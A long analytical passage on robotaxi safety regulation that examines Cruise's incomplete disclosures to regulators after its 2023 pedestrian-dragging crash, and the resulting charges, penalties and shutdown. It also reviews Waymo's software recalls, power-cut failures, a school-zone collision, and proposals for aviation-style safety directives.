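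The plan to wait for questions is a poor excuse in NHTSA's case, because the agency had emailed Cruise before the meeting with topics it wanted covered. These included how the car was controlled after the impact and whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped underneath. According to notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff drafted an answer, but after the meeting with NHTSA they marked the question in their talking points as not discussed.

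The answers Cruise did give may have made things worse. According to meeting notes, an NHTSA official asked whether a remote assistant could detect a trapped pedestrian, then whether the sensors could, and Wood said yes to both. The second answer was misleading at best, since the software had never identified the woman's legs as part of a person. Wood also said, or agreed, that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel thinks he meant that the car should stay still during the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that it had already moved with her underneath.

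Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting said Wood played the full 45-second video. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. An examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive, but Quinn Emanuel concluded that he had probably played or tried to play the full video.

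That dispute matters less than Cruise's failure to mention the dragging, which it could have done in one sentence regardless of Wood's internet connection. Some employees later said they had heard that a colleague at the meeting was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed. One recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet", though this was second-hand.

The CPUC and Cruise also disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the commission the video. Cruise's representative said that he offered during the call and that the commission's analyst declined. She said in a sworn declaration that he made no such offer. Internal messages from before the dispute support his account of the offer. Cruise's larger problem is that he followed approved talking points that left out the dragging.

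The video played properly at the afternoon meeting with the city's agencies, and the officials saw the car's second movement. One of Cruise's own presenters, who was seeing the video for the first time, thought the movement "very obvious". Cruise confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

By then Cruise had good reason to be sure of the facts. Just after noon, its engineers had shown managers a chart of the car's movements. At a second presentation, the chief executive and chief operating officer declined to ground the fleet. Nobody at Cruise called NHTSA or the DMV back to correct the morning's briefings, and that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash, the company's leaders disbanded the crisis team.

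### The written reports

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October. Less than an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although NHTSA's instructions require a description of events before, during and after a crash.

The paralegal who wrote the report said he did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to several people, including the deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that morning. They changed some of the wording, such as "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but no one discussed adding the second movement.

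A week later, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was anything new, particularly about the woman's condition. One of them, referring only to her condition, replied that there wasn't. The paralegal took this to mean that nothing at all was new and filed a ten-day report stating that there were no updates, although Forbes had published the story of the dragging four days earlier. There is no evidence that a lawyer reviewed the report.

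The DMV had already suspended Cruise when the company filed its 30-day report on 3 November. The report finally included the second movement, after General Motors urged Cruise's chief legal officer to make the account complete. One of Cruise's lawyers had still thought this unnecessary because the recall report would cover the same facts.

The DMV had similar trouble getting the video. On 10 October it asked for footage from nine cameras, starting a minute before the collision. Three days later Cruise instead showed a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, without the angles that captured the impact and the pull-over most clearly. DMV officials objected at once, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

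### The Quinn Emanuel review

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed "poor leadership", mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to the government and the public. It found that the evidence did not establish that employees intended to mislead regulators.

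The firm mainly argued that a cover-up would have made no sense. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to three city agencies, any of which could have told the DMV. This is good evidence against a plan to suppress the video everywhere, but weaker evidence about the decision to say nothing in a particular meeting, because an employee can hope an official won't notice something without planning to hide it from every agency.

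The review has other limits. Cruise and General Motors commissioned it, and the firm did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. The firm left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers, and it was still reviewing documents when it published its findings.

Layoffs made it harder to find witnesses. Cruise cut 24 percent of its staff in December 2023, and Quinn Emanuel learned of the two remote assistants only after that. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. The firm also failed to interview four other contractors who had been at the scene. It did not consider the missing interviews essential, but these people were among the best placed to say what Cruise could have known on the night of the crash.

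Smith adds that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors, Cruise's parent company. Cruise sent NHTSA the first complete crash report because of pressure from General Motors, so it would be useful to know when General Motors executives learned of the dragging and what else they told Cruise to do.

### The false report charge

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if Cruise met its obligations for three years. Cruise had to cooperate with government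 investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

The prosecutors and Quinn Emanuel agree on most of the events but differ on intent. Both accept that staff tried to show NHTSA the full video, that technical problems interfered, and that Cruise sent a copy the same day. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone meant to mislead a regulator, but Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to influence an investigation.

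Quinn Emanuel's findings and the charge may differ partly because the firm assessed all of Cruise's dealings with regulators, while the charge concerns a written report. The paralegal's ignorance doesn't clear the company, because others who received the draft knew about the dragging. But Cruise had sent a video contradicting the report an hour before filing it, which fits carelessness better than a considered plan.

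The admission still deserves more weight than the review's finding on intent. Prosecutors had access to witnesses and some privileged documents, and Cruise had strong reason not to admit intent. But Cruise made the admission in a negotiated settlement, which companies sometimes accept to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. No court tested the evidence, and prosecutors did not identify in their announcement who had the intent.

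### The suspension order

The DMV gave two grounds for suspending Cruise. First, the car's behaviour after the collision raised concerns that Cruise's driverless test cars also could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Second, Cruise had not disclosed on 3 October that the car had pulled over, which made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe.

The order took effect immediately, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers. To get its driverless permission back, it had to show that it had corrected the problems. The DMV asked for:

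- an analysis of the root cause of the crash
- the changes Cruise had made, with a demonstration of how it had tested them
- changes to its safety procedures and hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, with updated training
- an explanation of why it had not shared complete, unedited data at first, and what it would do differently
- an analysis of whether the car's movement after its first stop was an unreasonable risk
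- everything it had given NHTSA for the federal investigation

Full disclosure on 3 October might not have saved the permit, because the first ground for withdrawing it would have remained. But the DMV would have had three more weeks to act on that ground. During those weeks, Cruise ran driverless cars with software that could still pull over after hitting a pedestrian, and the DMV lacked the information it needed to decide whether to allow this.

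Vogt, the chief executive, phoned the DMV's director that morning in what he called a "Hail Mary" attempt to prevent the suspension. Soon after the order, he posted that Cruise had proactively shared information with its regulators, including the full video. The CPUC objected that it had waited 15 days for a full account. It had asked for information on 5 October, and Cruise had replied on the last permitted day with the video and a written summary that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging.

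The DMV based its permit decisions on evidence that Cruise controlled. The company's account of the crash accurately described the Nissan, the traffic signal and the braking, but left out the fact most relevant to whether the cars should stay on the road. An official who receives an account like that may see no reason to ask for more.

A regulator could reduce this dependence fairly easily. Cruise's system had produced the 45-second video by 2:14 a.m., and nobody had chosen where to cut it. A permit could require the company to send such a video to every agency that regulates it as soon as the file exists, with a written account of each movement the car made until staff recovered it. Agencies could also share what they receive. NHTSA had the video by early afternoon on 3 October, and three city agencies had watched it by the evening, but the DMV did not have its own copy until the 13th. The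 power under the 2026 rules to withdraw a deployment permit over misleading information helps only after somebody has discovered what is missing.

### Penalties and the federal investigation

On 1 December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for withholding information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to report more data on collisions and on stops in a minimal risk condition. An administrative law judge refused Cruise's request for mediation and told the company to bring a witness with personal knowledge of the Quinn Emanuel review to a hearing in February 2024.

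NHTSA announced a larger civil penalty, $1.5 million, for incomplete crash reports, two of which concerned the October crash. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and amended four to add details about what the automated system had done. The penalty was part of a consent order, a binding settlement with the agency. The order was to last two years, with an optional third, and required quarterly meetings about Cruise's operations, according to ABC News' *NHTSA*.

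The NHTSA and Justice Department penalties total $2 million. Cruise lost $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, or about $2 million every six hours. Penalties of this size could hardly change the company's behaviour by themselves. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it stopped the company's driverless business in California.

NHTSA had also begun a wider investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The agency had two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise's staff had argued against opening the investigation, saying it was unnecessary because the company had been cooperative. According to Cruise employees, an NHTSA official replied that the agency had learned about the dragging only from the video it received after the briefing.

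NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) states that the agency closed its investigation on 14 January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and had since gone out of business. Cruise had identified 2,759 reports about how its system avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions, and 1,113 of them involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, three of them with injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian.

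The investigation therefore never determined whether the cars were cautious enough. The recall covered what a car did after a collision, not how it approached people in crosswalks. Cruise had earlier called the October crash its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, a claim Quinn Emanuel repeated. NHTSA, however, counted three pedestrian collisions with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving, but a reviewer would need both sets of records before relying on either.

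### Why the service never came back

Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, including those in Texas and Arizona. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left the company, along with much of the senior leadership. In 2024 Cruise began again with human drivers, returning to the first stage of a rollout in cities where it had once carried passengers without a driver.

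That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service. It merged Cruise into its own technical team, which would work on driver assistance and later on autonomous cars for private owners, according to Engadget's *GM ends support for Cruise robotaxis*. Engadget suggests that the damage to public trust and safety had become too great to overcome. Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit* reports that GM's investors also sued over claims about how capable and commercially ready the robotaxis were, and that Cruise has contested the case.

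Lost trust forced Cruise to stop, but cost was at least as important in GM's decision to give up more than a year later. Vogt had been aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2025, an average of $250 million a quarter. Even that much revenue in late 2023 would have covered little more than a third of Cruise's third-quarter loss.

Garattoni's *Serviço de robotáxi não era 100% autônomo, revelam funcionários* relays New York Times reporting that Cruise had about 1.5 operations staff per car, who had to help each car every 2.5 to 5 miles. Garattoni concludes that this costs more than hiring a driver. That may be true of a car that works one shift, but a car running day and night would need about four full-time drivers. The frequency of help is more worrying, because Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance only about once every 200 miles in the summer of 2026. The two companies may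 count help differently, and Waymo had three more years to improve, but such a large difference suggests that Cruise's software was far from cheap to run.

GM had been willing to pay for this while it expected Cruise to grow quickly. Garattoni reports that GM thought the service could bring in up to $50 billion a year from 2030. The suspension removed most of the near-term growth but not the cost of developing the software. Competition made the delay more damaging. Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November, while Cruise was starting over with people at the wheel.

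Most likely, the crash and the incomplete disclosure caused a long interruption that Cruise was too expensive to survive. A company with lower costs might have had time to regain its permits. Cruise might also have kept GM's support for longer if it had told the DMV on 3 October about the dragging and returned to service sooner, but it would still have needed many more years of funding before making a profit.

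## Correcting faults that appear after expansion

Cruise lost its whole service after one crash. Waymo recalled its driving software six times between May 2025 and November 2026, and kept carrying passengers in most of its cities while it corrected the faults.

A company that finds a fault in a working fleet can change the software, keep the cars away from conditions that trigger it, put drivers back in the cars, or stop the service. Only new software removes the fault, but engineers first have to find the cause, and a hurried update can introduce another fault. A restriction can take effect the same day, because the company only needs to know where the cars go wrong. Putting drivers back is practical for a test fleet but hardly for a large service. A car that runs day and night needs about four full-time drivers, so the 3,871 cars in one of Waymo's 2026 recalls would have needed more than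 15,000.

### Recalls when the company owns the cars

Waymo's recalls consist mainly of a report to NHTSA that describes the defect, the affected software and the remedy. A carmaker that recalls cars it has sold must also notify the owners, who then usually take them to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the software itself, so it has no outside owners to notify. Its cars can keep driving during a recall, and it has sometimes updated every car before filing the report.

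The dates below come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, except those for the two recalls of November 2026. Those come from *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

| Fault | First case listed | Remedy across the fleet | Recall | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
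| Hitting gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | Decided 1 May 2025 | 1,212 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Decided 2 December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Entering floodwater on faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day; software still to come in May | Decided 24 April 2026 | 3,791 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Decided 8 June 2026 | 3,871 |
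| Ignoring an officer hidden from view | May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 | Restrictions by 11 November; software still to come | Filed 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |

A recall filed after the fix doesn't warn the public while the risk is highest. It still leaves a written record of the cause and the dates, which NHTSA can later compare with how the cars behave.

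The fault that made cars hit gates and chains took the longest to correct. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo had already noticed the problem and was working on it. It later told NHTSA about nine more collisions, and none of the sixteen injured anyone. The final update reached every car two years after the first collision, by which time Waymo had opened its San Francisco and Los Angeles services to everyone.

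Driving more miles did expose this fault, but slowly. There were sixteen collisions in roughly 50 million driverless miles, or about one every 3 million miles, and the first happened when Waymo had driven only about a million.

### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 because of a media report about a car that had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records. Waymo first explained that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

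That month its engineers found a more general cause, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car could stop for a school bus, wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road.

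Waymo could not have found this fault from miles driven before August, because the older software did not behave that way. It could have looked for the fault by running the new release on recordings of earlier stops for school buses. The recall report doesn't describe the tests before release, so Waymo may have done this and missed the fault. In both this case and Cruise's, a rule meant to keep traffic moving made a car drive off when it should have stayed still.

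Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule. Every car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, but the violations continued.

On 20 November, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). It was the 20th citation of the school year in Austin. Waymo attributes only 12 citations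 to the August release, so at least eight of Austin's had another cause or one that Waymo had not yet traced.

A remote assistant's mistake can also cause a fault, as it did in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's predictions could not prevent this, because the wrong answer came from a person. Waymo would need a rule that keeps the car still while its cameras show an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

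Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo told Fox Business that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. If that is right, taking them off the road at school times could have made things worse, because some of their passengers would have ridden with human drivers instead. This is the best argument for refusing the district's request, but to make it convincing, Waymo needed to publish the rates for both its cars and human drivers. The district wanted the cars off the road for a few hours a day in one city, a small concession for a company that had just learned its correction was incomplete.

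Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

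That fact is less damning than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the period after the correction included most of a school year. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next seven, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than half. But a lower rate would still fall short of the recall's purpose, which was to make the cars stay stopped for school buses.

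California's DMV approved a much larger territory for Waymo the day after the district's letter, and Waymo expanded from five cities to fifteen over the following year. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so Waymo could open many more cities before investigators determine the probable cause.

### Restricting where the cars go

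Waymo reacted faster to floods. A car had already needed rescue from high water in San Antonio on 4 April 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026). On 20 April, floodwater carried off the car mentioned earlier, though Texas Public Radio placed the incident in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software had detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit but only slowed the car. Waymo responded the same day by restricting driving in places and weather where faster roads might flood. It also paused its San Antonio service.

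The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness probably existed for years, but mostly dry miles had not exposed it.

The restrictions apparently left gaps. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Waymo had the same difficulty on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the information its cars received about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.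 Elliot Slade, a passenger in a May incident, told CBS News that his car sped up as police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

This time Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways altogether. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. The DMV issued its ban two days later.

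A ban on all freeways is easy to enforce because the map shows which roads are freeways, but a ban on closed lanes or flooded roads works only if the company knows where they are. That information may be missing or an hour out of date, so the ban still depends partly on the car recognising the hazard, which it has just failed to do. After the second series of incidents in May, Waymo had good reason to resume on a few freeways first, with specialists at the wheel near work zones. It had public freeway service in only a handful of areas, so the delay would have affected a small part of its business.

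### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo introduced these checks during its early deployments, when the fleet was much smaller. During the power cut, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

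CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* adds that the mobile network failed, which cut cars off from the staff who could help them. Most cars pulled over, but there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo told city supervisors that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars by then, according to Reuters in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

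In ordinary traffic, 70 assistants are plenty. Waymo later reported a rate of one request per 200 miles in California. At that rate, 1,000 cars averaging 10 mph would make about 50 requests an hour, which two assistants could handle if each request took two minutes.

Now suppose that, in a power cut, every car drives for five minutes before it needs help, and each request still takes two minutes. Seventy assistants can answer 35 requests a minute. Without a queue, each car makes a request every seven minutes, so the assistants can keep up with 35 × 7 = 245 cars. If there are *N* cars, and *N* is more than 245, each car gets an answer every *N*/35 minutes and spends *N*/35 − 7 of those minutes waiting.

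| Cars in the area without power | Average wait for each answer |
|---|---|
| 245 | None |
| 500 | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 22 minutes |

These figures are illustrative, except for the number of assistants, and they assume that no other city needs help. In this example, doubling the fleet from 500 to 1,000 cars triples the wait, so a procedure that worked for a small fleet can fail for a large one. The queue is also harder to clear when stuck cars block each other, as Stanford CIS noted some did. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car separately.

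The power cut also shows the problem with safety estimates that assume events are independent. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck on its own about once every 1,000 days, an average of one car gets stuck each day. The average is the same if all 1,000 cars get stuck together about once every 1,000 days, but a small recovery crew can handle only the first situation.

After 500 days, the first fleet would have had about 500 stuck cars, enough to measure the rate well, while the second would still have a 61 percent chance of having had none. Adding cars or miles wouldn't improve the evidence about the second fleet, because that depends on the number of citywide power cuts. The rule of three could therefore give a very low upper bound on the failure rate of a fleet that would fail completely in its first power cut.

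Engineers can test for this without waiting for a power cut. They could simulate every car in the city with all the traffic lights off and compare the number of requests per minute with the number of staff. They would also need to simulate a mobile network failure at the same time, because a lost connection can strand cars too, as happened to Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan.

Waymo also took time to stop the service. At 4 p.m. it said it was still operating, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused service at 6 p.m., told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next day and was soon updating the whole fleet with more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

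A small warning came in April 2024, when one Waymo pulled over on a closed road near a San Francisco freeway ramp and others followed it. Six cars got stuck, and staff needed 30 minutes to clear them, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The update after the power cut did not solve the wider problem. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and Lurie asked for state standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

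Experts disagree about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup for remote operations. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. They may each be right about part of the problem, since backup staff would shorten the queue and a car that can leave the junction by itself does less harm while it waits. Koopman told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which could cut power, block roads and bring down the network at the same time.

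### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between that car and a large SUV, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Unlike the Cruise car in 2023, the Waymo stayed in its lane until a remote assistant, who had called 911, directed it to move.

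According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), Waymo says the car slowed to less than 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder. That is plausible, since software can start braking very quickly, but it assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) instead examines whether the car was cautious enough, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby.

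By a rough calculation from Waymo's own figure, the car would have stopped just short of the point where it hit the child if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17. At a constant braking force, a car loses the same amount of speed squared over the same distance. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, so it lost at least 17² − 6², or 253. At 15 mph, it would have had only 15², or 225, to lose. Even then, the child could still have run into the side of the car.

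The limit was 25 mph where the crash happened, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding in the zone a moment earlier. The published facts don't settle this, because the car had just turned from a stop sign and could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the zone. Even if the car never sped, a careful driver might have kept to 15 mph beside a queue of parents dropping off children.

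NHTSA opened its investigation five days after the crash, and neither federal agency had published a conclusion by late November. Waymo has not issued a recall over the crash, which may not have involved a software defect. Waymo could still reasonably slow its cars near schools at drop-off times before the agencies reach a conclusion. Its low overall rate of pedestrian injuries is weak evidence that its cars are safe there, because they drive only a small share of their miles past schools at those times.

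### Whether companies learn from each other

Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. In his summer 2026 essay *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov uses this case to argue that robotaxi companies keep repeating each other's failures. He also cites federal reports of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, and of passengers who opened doors into traffic. Bauranov, a principal at Boston Consulting Group, takes aviation as his model, possibly because he previously researched aviation safety with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA.

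After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, regulators required stall training for airline pilots worldwide, and Airbus replaced speed sensors across two aircraft models. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have a similar power. If one company's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, the agency would describe it, set a deadline and order every operator to test for it, correct it and prove the correction worked. Like the FAA, it would leave the method to each company. He also proposes common categories for incidents, reports of near misses, independent analysis of serious cases, and a confidential reporting channel like the one pilots use.

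After October 2023, for example, NHTSA could have ordered every company to show that its cars stay stopped after a collision until they confirm that nothing is under or attached to them. Waymo might then have found its own problem on a test track. The wording would have mattered a great deal, because an order limited to pedestrians would not have covered the barrier.

A newer case supports Bauranov. In May 2026 a Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic. When passing vehicles hid the officer, the car drove into the junction without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably follow the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. In 2023 Cruise's software had similar trouble with the hidden front half of a bus and with a pedestrian it lost track of. The faults differ in detail, but all three involved something important that the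 car had already seen. An order to test what happens when such things disappear from view would have helped every company.

Directives would help less with the school bus problem, because Waymo mostly repeated its own failure. They would also need staff to write and check them, and Bauranov notes that NHTSA lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025. But only a few companies run robotaxis in the United States, and their cars record nearly everything that happens, so sharing information about a failure should be much easier than it is among hundreds of airlines.

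Waymo generally answers such criticism by saying that it corrects faults across the whole fleet and that its cars crash less often than human drivers. After the school-bus incidents, it told Fox Business that it had "swiftly implemented software updates" and would keep improving. The Los Angeles Times found some support for this in federal data. Crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in Los Angeles County in a year as the fleet grew, but the company's crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

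The falling rate is good evidence that Waymo learns from common kinds of crash. It provides almost no evidence about the problems with school buses, freeway closures or the power cut, because Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, and a car stuck at a dead traffic light may never hit anything. Waymo could answer Bauranov better by publishing how often each recalled fault occurred per million miles before and after its correction.
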